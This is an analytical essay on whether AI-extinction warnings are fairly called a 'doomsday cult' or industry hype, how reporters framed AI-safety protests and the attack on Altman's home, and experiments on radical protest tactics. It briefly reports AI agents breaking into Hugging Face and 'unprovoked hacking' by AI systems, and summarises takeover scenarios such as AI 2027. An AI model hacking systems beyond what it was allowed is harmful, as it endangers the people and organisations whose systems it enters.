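By 2026 the label had become an accusation as well as an insult. On the day in April when a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. In September, three days after Coxon's warning, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) grouped him with earlier prophets of disaster. In November Recht (2026) called the people around him in the San Francisco Bay Area a "millenarian death cult" in *The Doom Franchise*, notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting.

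Writers who use the label "doomsday cult" make several different arguments. Some say that the belief looks like a religion, some that similar predictions have failed, and some that the believers behave like a sect. Any one of these could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Does it matter that the belief resembles a religion?

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, makes the most detailed comparison with religion. He thinks people in computing keep reinventing religious ideas because humans evolved those ideas to cope with anxiety about death and the future. One of his examples is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered with the US tax authority for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI. Another is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationalist web forum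 LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of the idea because he said it had harmed some readers.

The examples show that some people in technology think about AI in religious terms, but neither is a warning of extinction. Levandowski's church welcomes AI, and anyone who took the basilisk seriously would have a reason to build AI rather than stop it.

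Even if the belief that AI could cause human extinction exactly resembled a doomsday cult's beliefs, the resemblance would not show that it is false. August Kekulé said he arrived at the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained their experiments. Similarly, someone who first feared AI because they grew up expecting the Last Judgment may now give good reasons for that fear.

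A more careful version of the argument has merit. If people tend to believe in a coming end whether or not one is coming, the number of believers is very weak evidence that it is. Warnings inspired by films should be discounted similarly, but neither discount affects evidence that outsiders can check. Immortality among the stars resembles heaven at least as closely as an AI takeover resembles the end of the world, so an accelerationist who uses this argument against pessimists must also discount predictions of paradise.

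Andreessen also has an argument that doesn't depend on the cult label. In a June 2023 blog post quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that AI has no goals and does not want to kill anyone, because it is no more alive than a toaster. The usual reply is that a machine can do harm without being alive, as Bostrom's imagined paperclip machine does and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did.

### Do past predictions of doom count against this one?

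Issues & Insights' editors wrote that Coxon would worry them if they had not heard so many similar predictions. In 1970 the biologist Paul Ehrlich said that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve over the next ten years. In 1977 President Carter warned that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the following decade. RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) adds that Ehrlich offered in 1970 to bet at even money that England would not exist in 2000. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that the prices of five metals would rise over ten years, and lost.

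In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that fears of technological apocalypse follow a pattern. He finds no popular fear that technology would end civilisation until after the First World War, when it suddenly became widespread. The feared cause has changed many times since, from bombers to radioactive fallout, nuclear winter, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and now AI. Each time, he says, intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme. Some of them vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists, journalists and novelists repeat these predictions without the caveats. The public loses interest after 20 or 30 years, usually without anyone having refuted the argument. If AI follows the pattern, the fear that spread after ChatGPT will fade in the 2040s.

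This account fits Kelly's findings better than Festinger's, since most of Landau-Taylor's believers leave when nothing happens. It is also fairer than the editorial's argument, because Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its technical merits and that people are closer to being able to destroy civilisation than they were in 1918. He objects to the step from "possible in principle" to "soon", which he thinks AI campaigners make with impressive graphs and weak assumptions.

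Not every warning on these lists has clearly failed. The editors quote Greta Thunberg as saying in 2018 that climate change would wipe out humanity unless people stopped using fossil fuels within five years. The five years were only the deadline for ending fossil fuel use, so the prediction may well be wrong but it has not yet failed. Other warnings came partly true. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin said that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo.

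Some disasters also failed to arrive because people listened to the warnings. Landau-Taylor mentions that rich countries made industry clean up its smoke and waste in the 1970s, and that manufacturers replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Those warnings worked, so they shouldn't be counted as false alarms. This defence doesn't apply to Ehrlich, whose predicted famines failed to come mainly because farmers grew far more food than he thought possible.

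Another reply, which applies only to extinction, is that any list of past predictions will contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has faced eight such dangers. If each had a 1% chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all eight in about 92 out of 100 possible histories. If each had a 10% chance, it would survive all eight in about 43. In both cases, the survivors would record eight false alarms.

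Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence. If they may, the record favours the 1% figure over the 10% figure by about two to one; otherwise it favours neither. Either way, eight failed predictions of extinction are much weaker evidence than they seem. But the reply doesn't cover most of Ehrlich's errors, because a famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left plenty of people to say he was right. If civilisation had been in danger of ending as often as the prophets said, survivors should also have seen more disasters that nearly ended it.

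The record is therefore a good reason to distrust confident dates. Campaigners have supplied one in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project and co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker noted in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay published in late November, that 2027 was about six weeks away. The AI Futures Project has explained that 2027 was its single most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. In the scenario, the machines kill nearly everyone in mid-2030. People who remember only the title will probably count it as a failed doomsday prediction on 1 January 2028. Yudkowsky avoids this by refusing to give dates, though his critics can then complain that nothing could prove him wrong.

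Sceptics have made poor predictions too. In the open letter turning down Alexander's challenge to a public debate in September 2026, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险*. In his reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander says that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since 2019. They mostly argue about the questions that matter, which are what intelligence is and whether it brings a desire to dominate.

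Professional forecasters take past failures into account and still put the risk above zero. In one study, 89 superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, and other experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly one in 260, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). That is far below Alexander's estimate of 20%, but far above the risk that people accept from an aircraft or a bridge. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by the newspaper, thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but that the huge spread of estimates suggests nobody knows.

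### Do the people behave like a sect?

The evidence that they are a doomsday cult is mostly anecdotal, though some comes from members. Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". Epstein thinks both camps in the AI debate are so confident that they could justify almost anything, and that both want to convert everybody else. Yudkowsky wrote the movement's central texts and founded its main forum, and many members live, work and socialise together.

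Brennan's parties are also evidence against the cult charge. A cult normally keeps its members away from people who reject its teaching, but these guests drink with the people they think are ending the world. The guests also publish their reasoning for anyone to criticize.

The charge matters most because it affects how much weight a listener should give to the group's agreement. If a thousand people all took their view from Yudkowsky, their agreement is closer to one opinion than to a thousand independent ones. The problem extends beyond the rationalists to AI companies. Landau-Taylor writes in Palladium that Yudkowsky's predictions inspired Altman, Musk and Amodei to found their companies, and Torres describes Anthropic as essentially an effective altruist company. Warnings from Anthropic staff, including Coxon and Hubinger, are therefore not clearly independent of the subculture.

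People have also come to fear AI without joining any group. Decades before Yudkowsky was born, Turing expected machines to take control. When the BBC's *Newsnight* asked the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in September about Hubinger's estimate, he called it "not unreasonable". The physicist Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

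Belief in the danger is also no longer limited to a small group with special knowledge. More than a third of the adults in the Public First poll saw at least a significant risk, and few of them can have learned of it on LessWrong. Fortune (2026) attributes the reach of Coxon's warning partly to existing public anger, since a majority had turned against data centres in February and March. There was no such backlash when Hinton gave his warning in 2023.

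### The rival reading: industry hype

Some critics see people who warn of AI extinction as sincere cultists, while others dismiss the warnings as industry hype. On the second view, talk of extinction is marketing, because a product that might end the world must be immensely powerful.

The science writer Philip Ball gives one of the best versions of this argument in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026). He found it odd that two little-known researchers could set off a panic with claims that others had made for years. He says journalists hardly questioned them because they assumed that the people who build a technology know best where it will lead. Ball blames the industry for encouraging this deference. Its leaders have presented themselves as men of genius whose inventions nobody else can understand, and they have drawn on the long history of stories about intelligent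 machines, so in his account the films help the companies.

Ball thinks the leaders have told the story so successfully that they seem to believe it themselves. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he argued that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Véliz is more cautious and suspects that for some people the forecasts might be "a marketing strategy, at least in part". She is more worried that executives are gambling with other people's lives, as bankers did before 2008, while offering to manage the risk.

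Recht combines the cult and hype readings. He thinks scenarios such as *AI 2027* collect the hopes of engineers, executives and investors, and are therefore "design documents, not forecasts". This doesn't make the danger smaller, because a scenario is more likely to happen if companies with trillions of dollars are trying to carry it out than if a few bloggers made it up. Recht seems to accept this, since he says people should be scared of what the technologists want.

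The idea that the warnings are hype fits an executive who warns of catastrophe while raising money. It fits Hinton and Coxon much less well, since both left their companies to speak. It also doesn't explain why Andreessen, who has a financial interest in AI, has spent years attacking the warnings, even though good advertising for the industry ought to please him. A frightening reputation can bring a company customers, but it also attracts regulators, and in the polls of autumn 2026 most Americans favoured a slowdown. In any case, a claim can be true whatever the speaker's motive or religious upbringing, as it would be if a tobacco company admitted in its own interest that smoking kills.

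### The comparison with climate activists

Climate activists have faced the same charge for longer. *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom*, a partisan article in The Dossier, calls fear of AI "the climate template", in which people keep demanding state control although the predicted catastrophe never arrives. It portrays McKibben, who wrote an early book on global warming, as taking up one apocalypse after another. But McKibben said he signed the AI statement because people had ignored the early warnings about the climate, and he thought it would be smart to think this one through. Recht, who sympathises with climate activists, still finds their language uncomfortably close to that of the AI pessimists, because both groups point to a rising curve and say that everyone dies if it continues.

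A *New York Times* essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* reports in Romanian, gives a good explanation of why warnings of AI extinction are called cultish. Someone who extrapolates a rising trend and presents the result as humanity's possible fate will sound like a prophet, even if they are trying to prevent it. Listeners react to the form of the warning before considering its content.

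Climate change shows that a warning's doomsday form reveals little about its accuracy. Landau-Taylor dismisses the idea that warming will make the planet uninhabitable, but he accepts that emissions could raise temperatures by several degrees and cause substantial disruption. Critics who spoke of a climate cult could mock both claims at once. But anyone can check climate forecasts against each year's temperatures. Nobody has an equivalent measurement for the approach of an AI takeover, so people who doubt that warning have less to judge it by besides the character of those who give it.

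None of these writers offers evidence that the label cost climate activists any support. After decades of such mockery, 41% of American voters in Pew's October survey still called environment and climate policy very important to their vote. The figure might have been higher without the mockery, or the mockery might have reached only people who already disagreed. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, claims instead that talk of doom may itself be counterproductive, even though the dangers of AI are real. He prefers careful safety engineering, independent oversight and legal liability. Researchers can test whether frightening people makes them more or less willing to support such measures, but calling the frightened people a cult doesn't help answer that question.

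## How have radical protests about AI been interpreted?

Most people will learn about a protest outside an AI company from an article or a clip, so a reporter will have interpreted the protest before they do.

Researchers who study news coverage have found that reporters often stress how odd or disorderly protesters are and say little about their case, a pattern known as the protest paradigm. Joseph Chan and Chin-Chuan Lee gave one of its first descriptions in a 1984 study of how Hong Kong newspapers covered civil protests. Reporters who follow the paradigm lead with scuffles, arrests or strange clothes, rely on police and officials for the facts, and mention the protesters' demands late or not at all. They may do this without disliking the cause, because a costume is easy to show in one photograph, while a proposal for an international treaty takes several paragraphs to explain.

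A reporter who wants to portray protesters as odd could describe them as believing a film fantasy or belonging to a doomsday cult. The same reporter could also treat them as a security threat, as people who have fallen for industry hype, or as citizens making an ordinary political demand. Nobody seems to have published a systematic content analysis of news about AI protests, in which researchers code a large sample of articles by fixed rules. Comparing a few articles can show how particular writers interpreted a protest, but not how common those interpretations were or whether readers accepted them.

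### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. Four days later Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker and former AI researcher, began one outside Google DeepMind in London, where Denys Sheremet soon joined him.

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and work for an international halt, and he wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to explain what right he had to risk other people's lives. Trazzi asked only that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say publicly that he would halt the most advanced models if every other major company did. Trazzi ended his protest after about a week, when he had a fainting episode and two doctors advised him to stop, while Reichstadter continued for 30 days.

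George Kelly and Ezra Wallach's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reads as a report on a civic protest, and mostly avoids treating Reichstadter as an oddity for starving himself because he thinks everyone may die. It sets out his three demands, mentions his earlier hunger strike over climate change, and quotes a 71-year-old supporter who was worried about jobs, privacy and data centres. It also describes a video call in which Reichstadter told Sheremet the story of Sodom and Gomorrah, where God agrees to spare Sodom if Abraham can find ten righteous people in it. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," Reichstadter said. A writer who thought of the strikers as a doomsday cult could have opened with this exchange, but the article puts it in the middle, as encouragement between two hunger strikers.

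Coverage of the London strikers in the magazine *Dazed* was similar. In *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, Waite (2025) let them explain their demand at length and included Trazzi's complaint that many people had misinterpreted it as a call to stop AI development tomorrow. The quotation marks in the headline probably show only that the word was the protesters', not that the magazine doubted it, since the article itself warns that catastrophe may be on the way. The clearest sign of the protest paradigm is the label "WTF?!" at the start of TechSpot's *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*, though the article then gives a fair account of Reichstadter's demands.

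Joe Wilkins's articles for the technology site Futurism combined sympathy for the strike with the view that the industry is hyping AI. In *Anti-AI Activist on Day Three of Hunger Strike Outside Anthropic’s Headquarters*, he presented Reichstadter as unmoved by the industry's appeal. He then reported the view of some scholars that the race to human-level AI is a "calculated campaign" by rich companies to hold on to investors and frighten regulators. If the scholars are right, Reichstadter was risking his health in response to marketing, but Wilkins didn't draw this conclusion. Six days later, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*, he instead criticized the companies by quoting them. Amodei had called human-level AI a "marketing term", yet his co-founder expected it by 2027 or 2028.

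Kelly and Wallach, Waite and Wilkins didn't compare the strikers to characters in a film or call them a cult. The harshest judgement came from someone familiar with the cause, who commented on a copy of Reichstadter's statement, *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter wrote that the strike felt closer to "delusional self-harm" than to legitimate protest, reasoning that a hunger strike has to coerce its target or win public attention, and that this one would do neither because AI safety was not close to becoming a salient issue. The commenter objected to the tactic but did not criticise the belief behind it.

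Waite also reported that many workers looked at the floor as they passed, while a few researchers from DeepMind and Meta stopped to talk. Adil, a 28-year-old student who had organised protests in Pakistan, found the strike "really shocking and interesting", mainly because he had never seen a technology worker protest there. He belongs to groups that lead pro-Palestinian protests in Britain, and he praised the level of organising he saw in London. When Trazzi later released *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a 22-minute documentary about the strike, he wrote that DeepMind employees had supported the strike internally, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

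### The lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025

Reichstadter had co-founded Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, with Sam Kirchner. The two met through PauseAI, which forbids illegal action. Stop AI's members blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters and carried a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". In autumn 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted to talk about more than extinction because people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". According to Morgan (2026), in an essay for the online magazine UnHerd, this change apparently frustrated Kirchner, who stormed out while the group was making plans in November.

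That month OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of an alleged threat by Kirchner. Everyone who wrote about the incident treated it partly as a security matter, but they differed in how much of the allegation they accepted as fact. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, described the threat as "purportedly made by an activist" and noted that details were still emerging. It reported that both Stop AI and PauseAI had condemned any form of violence, but was mostly about whether AI safety should become a mass movement. It cited the researcher Anton Leicht, who had argued that popular campaigning would link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters".

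Techdirt, a technology blog, called Kirchner "the current fugitive", which suggests guilt in a way that "purportedly" does not. Its profile of Stop AI's founders then described Reichstadter, who had worked as a jeweller for 20 years and had protested about climate change and abortion. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, and declared that it was "time to stop the machine". In a profile of anti-AI activists, readers could easily miss that the quotation was not about AI.

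According to Morgan, Reichstadter had also left Stop AI in August, three months before the lockdown and just before his hunger strike. Wilkins had described the strike as part of Reichstadter's work for Stop AI. Reporters who treat campaigners as one group can make one person look suspect because of what another did, even when their facts about each are correct.

### The San Francisco march of September 2026

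On 17 September 2026, protesters marched from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's offices and then to City Hall. It was the last day of Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference that had brought around 43,000 people to the city. Because this was an ordinary march rather than a blockade, it was the mildest of the protests and should have been the easiest to interpret as civic protest.

Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) treats the protest almost entirely as a political campaign. It reports the demands for a pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency, and the appeal to employees to resign. One organiser, Hunter Glenn, said that AI could threaten human survival and that both parties should care about it. The most dramatic detail is a chalk message on the pavement, "Extinction is on the table", which the article includes without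 comment.

The local television station KTVU gave less space to the protesters' case. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, counted about two dozen people who had come to express "their disapproval of artificial intelligence". This description omits their demands, though KTVU's preview of the march had explained their call for a pause and their alarm about "unprovoked hacking" by AI systems.

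In a later report, KTVU's *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (2026), Reichstadter said that AI systems had done things that would amount to 17 felonies if humans had done them, and that nobody had been charged. "The next step is bodies in the street," he said. He may have meant that protesters would block roads, which would fit his history, or that AI would start to kill people. A viewer who remembered the lockdown could have taken the remark as a threat. KTVU broadcast it without explanation, and it is more memorable than the call for a treaty.

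Critics on the right read the march as a staged panic. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, on the conservative site HotAir, Welborn (2026) reposted a piece by Leslie Eastman of Legal Insurrection. Eastman grouped the march with earlier "mass hysteria events" that she blamed on leftists and their allies in the media, and wrote that the custom T-shirts and careful message "smack of something other than a grassroots movement". Her view is close to the cult reading in treating the fear as irrational and contagious, but she also suspects that somebody organised it on purpose. It reverses the industry-hype reading, which blames the companies.

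T-shirts are poor evidence, since any two dozen people can order some. The suspicion about money has slightly more basis, because people who work in technology do fund several campaigns against rapid AI development, but Eastman offered no evidence that anyone had paid for this march. Eastman also quoted the *New York Post*, which stressed that the protest drew "only a small crowd". Two months earlier, on Saturday 11 July, Trazzi had led about 400 people past the same companies. The September march began at nine on a Thursday morning, when most people are at work.

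The Indian newspaper Financial Express interpreted the July march in another way. The headline of its article *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) presented the march as a protest by workers and students "as layoffs surge". The marchers did mention job cuts, but their one formal demand was that the heads of the major companies commit to a pause if the others did the same. Readers in a country with a large software industry may well have found layoffs the more natural explanation.

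### Pull the Plug in London

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, founded the British group Pull the Plug, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In September 2026, one of its members stood on a chair at an AI conference in London and gave a speech until staff removed her. Soon afterwards, activists unfurled a banner at a technology industry dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was due to speak, and shouted until security wrestled them out.

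A long article in the *Guardian*, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted in full, opens with the dinner. It is broadly sympathetic and gives a good deal of space to Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, and who joined after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But it calls the activists "a cell" who "plot" in a bar under a bridge, and describes them crossing the Thames as darkness falls. This vocabulary comes from spy fiction and was probably used for fun, but it makes a protest with a banner and some shouting sound slightly conspiratorial.

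The speech at the conference shows how a reporter's choice of quotations can change the impression readers get of a protest. The *Guardian* quoted the activist's warning that, at best, the men in charge of AI are "completely incompetent" and, at worst, "we are all being led into a disaster". A Turkish report, *Londra'da yapay zeka etkinliği, Pull the Plug eylemiyle kesintiye uğradı*, includes that passage too, but begins with her claims that AI steals from people and that 500 data centres could push two thirds of the country into drought. Later in the report, she mentions people's fear of a 10% chance that AI will destroy everyone within ten years. Someone who read only the Turkish report would mainly learn about a protest over water, poverty and billionaires, while someone who read only the *Guardian* would learn about a protest over looming disaster.

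The Croatian education site Srednja.hr drew on the *Guardian* but misread the aim of the group Pull the Plug. Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* says the group is fighting for a ban on AI, and that its name refers to the idea that people can solve the problems of AI by switching off the data centres that run it. But *About Us*, on the group's own website, states that its members are not "anti-AI" and want to pull the plug on "Big Tech's undemocratic control". They call for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI.

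This looks like assimilation, since the writer seems to have inferred the demand from the name. Switching off the machine is what Skynet's operators try to do in *Terminator 2* and what Dave Bowman does to HAL. The Croatian article also compares people who fear AI will make us stupid, though not the protesters, to *Idiocracy*, a comedy about a future in which everyone has become stupid.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

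In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. This was violence, not radical protest, and accounts that distinguish the two are more useful than those that don't. The *Guardian* article attributes the Molotov cocktail to "another protester" immediately after a sentence about Wynd Kaufmyn, who went to jail in August for blocking the entrance to OpenAI. The phrase puts her and the attacker in the same category.

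*Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) names the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama. Abrams writes that he had a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill. Moreno-Gama had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. Neither Abrams, in July, nor the *Guardian*, in October, reported a verdict. Moreno-Gama's guilt and motives therefore remain allegations, though Abrams treats the motive as settled.

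Two writers blamed apocalyptic language for the attack but accused different people of using it. Abrams mainly blamed the heads of AI companies, and compared the effect of their warnings with that of apocalyptic belief in the Islamic State and among far-right extremists. Abrams also discussed the Zizians, a "cult-like" offshoot of the rationalist community that investigators have linked to six deaths. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, pointed instead to Eliezer Yudkowsky. She told Fortune (2026) that such language could radicalise "young, anxious followers" "even without explicit calls for violence". Both writers combine the cult reading with the security reading, because they treat the belief itself as the source of the danger.

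Abrams quotes a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so belief in a coming catastrophe can't be enough to explain violence, though it may still push a few unstable people towards it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, cautioned in the same *Fortune* article that it was easy to "conflate all of these groups", and separated people who want to destroy technology by force from those who want to regulate or pause it. He told the *Guardian* in the autumn that violence was likely to become more prominent if governments ignored demands for accountability, which attributes it to politics rather than to apocalyptic belief.

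### What protesters did with the images

Protesters supplied some of the film imagery themselves. In March 2026 about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI to object to its contract with the Pentagon. They chanted "1, 2, 3, 4, we don't want a robot war!", and one organiser wore a cardboard robot mask and called himself "The Last Friendly Robot", according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Platformer's writer found a "certain dark comedy" in the scene but, rather than mock it, asked the organiser for his reasons and reported that he was worried about mass surveillance and about weapons that kill without a human in control.

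Another protester, the retired teacher Rick Girling, pointed to a humanoid robot on a sign as the kind of thing he feared. The writer told him it was an AI-generated joke picture of Altman and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, posing with the Terminator. "It looks so real!" Girling said. In a reversal of the film-fantasy reading, he took a film character for a real weapon, perhaps because military robots no longer seemed far-fetched to him. He had also read a critical book about OpenAI and disliked the power of billionaires, so his objections didn't depend on the picture.

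Pull the Plug used science-fiction imagery in the name of its "March Against The Machines", which it called for 5 December 2026 in London. The name sounds like John Connor's resistance in the *Terminator* films, or possibly the rock band Rage Against the Machine. But *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group's appeal, asks for regulation and is about misinformation, surveillance, data centres and stolen copyright. It doesn't mention extinction, and it invites people to march in climate, anti-racist, trade-union and student blocs.

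Stop AI changed in a similar way when Hall moved it away from slogans about everyone dying. Most groups have also tried to avoid being seen as a security threat by condemning violence, and PauseAI refuses to break the law at all. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's international organisation, told the *Guardian* that disruptive direct action was "extremely counterproductive". He predicted that it would provoke an "immune response" from society and let companies call campaigners criminals. Experiments on other movements' radical tactics can help to test this prediction.

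This caution has itself puzzled reporters. When 22-year-old Elliot Callender went on hunger strike outside Anthropic in late November 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) noted a gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures, which seemed odd "for a movement about the apocalypse". Critics can call campaigners a cult if they act as though the world may end, but people may doubt that they mean it if they behave like any other pressure group. Callender's sign, "Stop doing really stupid idea", avoids both complaints. It seems to be a pun on the initials of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

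### Who joined, and why

PauseAI's sign-ups suggest that the events of 2026 brought in many more people. According to the *Guardian*, the number of new volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in, and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. The figures come from PauseAI, which has an interest in publicising them. They also count only people who volunteered, so they don't show how many others saw the same news and were unmoved.

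They also don't show that protest recruited anyone. PauseAI held protests in Paris, London and Berlin in the week of the 681, so the protests and the news could both have contributed, although the timing fits the news better. Emma says she joined Pull the Plug because of the break-in and Coxon. People like her were already alarmed when they joined the protest movement.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, noticed the change while handing out leaflets at Brixton tube station in London. People approached him every few minutes, which made it "the easiest flyering we've ever done". They mostly talked about children no longer learning to think at school and careless AI-generated work at the office. Miller heard more about "killing everyone" from young people. This is his recollection, not a survey, and people who stop to talk to a campaigner are probably more interested in the subject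 than those who don't.

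## Does an existing image of the cause change the effect of radical protest?

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI predicts that disruptive protest will turn the public against AI campaigners. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on protest about AI, so the best evidence comes from experiments on protest for other causes, mostly climate change and animal rights. Participants in those experiments already had some image of the cause, as most people do of dangerous AI. But no researcher has compared a familiar cause with an unfamiliar one, so the effect of an existing image can only be inferred.

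### What disruption does to the protesters and their cause

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments on how people react to extreme protest, such as blocking highways and vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. People supported a movement less when its members used extreme tactics, because they thought the actions immoral and identified less with the activists. Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, reports that the experiments had 3,399 participants in total and that the tactics put off both neutral observers and supporters. Most Americans must already have had an opinion on Trump and abortion, so a well-known cause doesn't protect a movement from a backlash against its tactics.

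The "dilemma" is that extreme tactics also bring publicity that quieter ones don't. James Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments leave out this benefit, because every participant reads about the protest. To use invented numbers, a march that wins over 2% of the 10,000 people who hear of it gains 200 supporters, while a blockade that wins over only 0.1% of two million people gains 2,000. The argument matters most for causes that few people think about, such as existential risk from AI. But it works only if the blockade wins over more people than it loses. Otherwise, a larger audience means a larger net loss of support.

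Two experiments that compared disruptive protest with no protest reached different conclusions. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Clara Vandeweerdt reports preliminary results from a test of real British news coverage. She and her colleagues looked for every mainstream article about a disruptive environmental protest in the two years up to October 2025, and drew 100 at random, favouring those with larger audiences. They gave one article each to 2,573 people and none to another 649. Roughly 26% of readers and 13% of non-readers named the environment among the country's top problems. Support for policies such as ending the sale of new petrol and diesel vehicles by 2035 was about 3 points higher among readers than the 47% among non-readers. However, the share who saw themselves as environmentalists was about 5 points lower among readers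 than the 54% among non-readers.

The gain in policy support is uncertain, because a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about four points. The gain in salience is much larger. Almost all the readers must already have known about climate change, so the article must have worked mainly as a reminder. A protest can therefore raise the salience of an issue people already know well, at least for the few minutes between reading an article and answering a question.

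*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a less favourable result from France. Each participant in a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens saw either no protest or one of four climate protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. The reductions were larger when the protest was more extreme. The French sample was much larger than the British one, but the British participants read real news articles. Either the country or the material could explain the difference in results.

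Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jarren Nylund and colleagues gave 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults a description of either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. In both samples, people who read about the blockade thought the protesters more immoral and supported them less. Among the British adults, who answered more detailed questions, those who read about the blockade were also more concerned about climate change and more inclined to act. Nylund suggests that people may keep supporting climate action even when they dislike the activists, because the problem is so widely recognised.

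If he is right, familiarity would protect a cause, though not the people who protest for it. But climate change was just as familiar in France, where support for climate policy fell. Nylund also compared against a rally rather than no protest. People recognise climate change as a real problem, whereas many know AI catastrophe as a film plot, so familiarity may protect the cause of AI risk less.

### How a radical group can help a moderate one

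Fournes is worried about groups like his own, which don't take part in disruptive protest. But such protest may help them, because people judge by comparison. A group that organises marches may look sensible beside one that throws stones. Psychologists call this a contrast effect, and it would make the radical flank effect positive for the moderate group.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two invented animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, drenched streets and meat lorries in the blood and entrails of slaughtered animals, and in some cases advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals,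 which held demonstrations with singing and speeches. Support for this moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 among people who had read about the radical tactics, and 5.01 among the rest.

In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about two invented climate groups. The first either marched peacefully or damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. The second lobbied governments, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Support for the second group was 73 out of 100 when the first group was radical and 69 when it wasn't.

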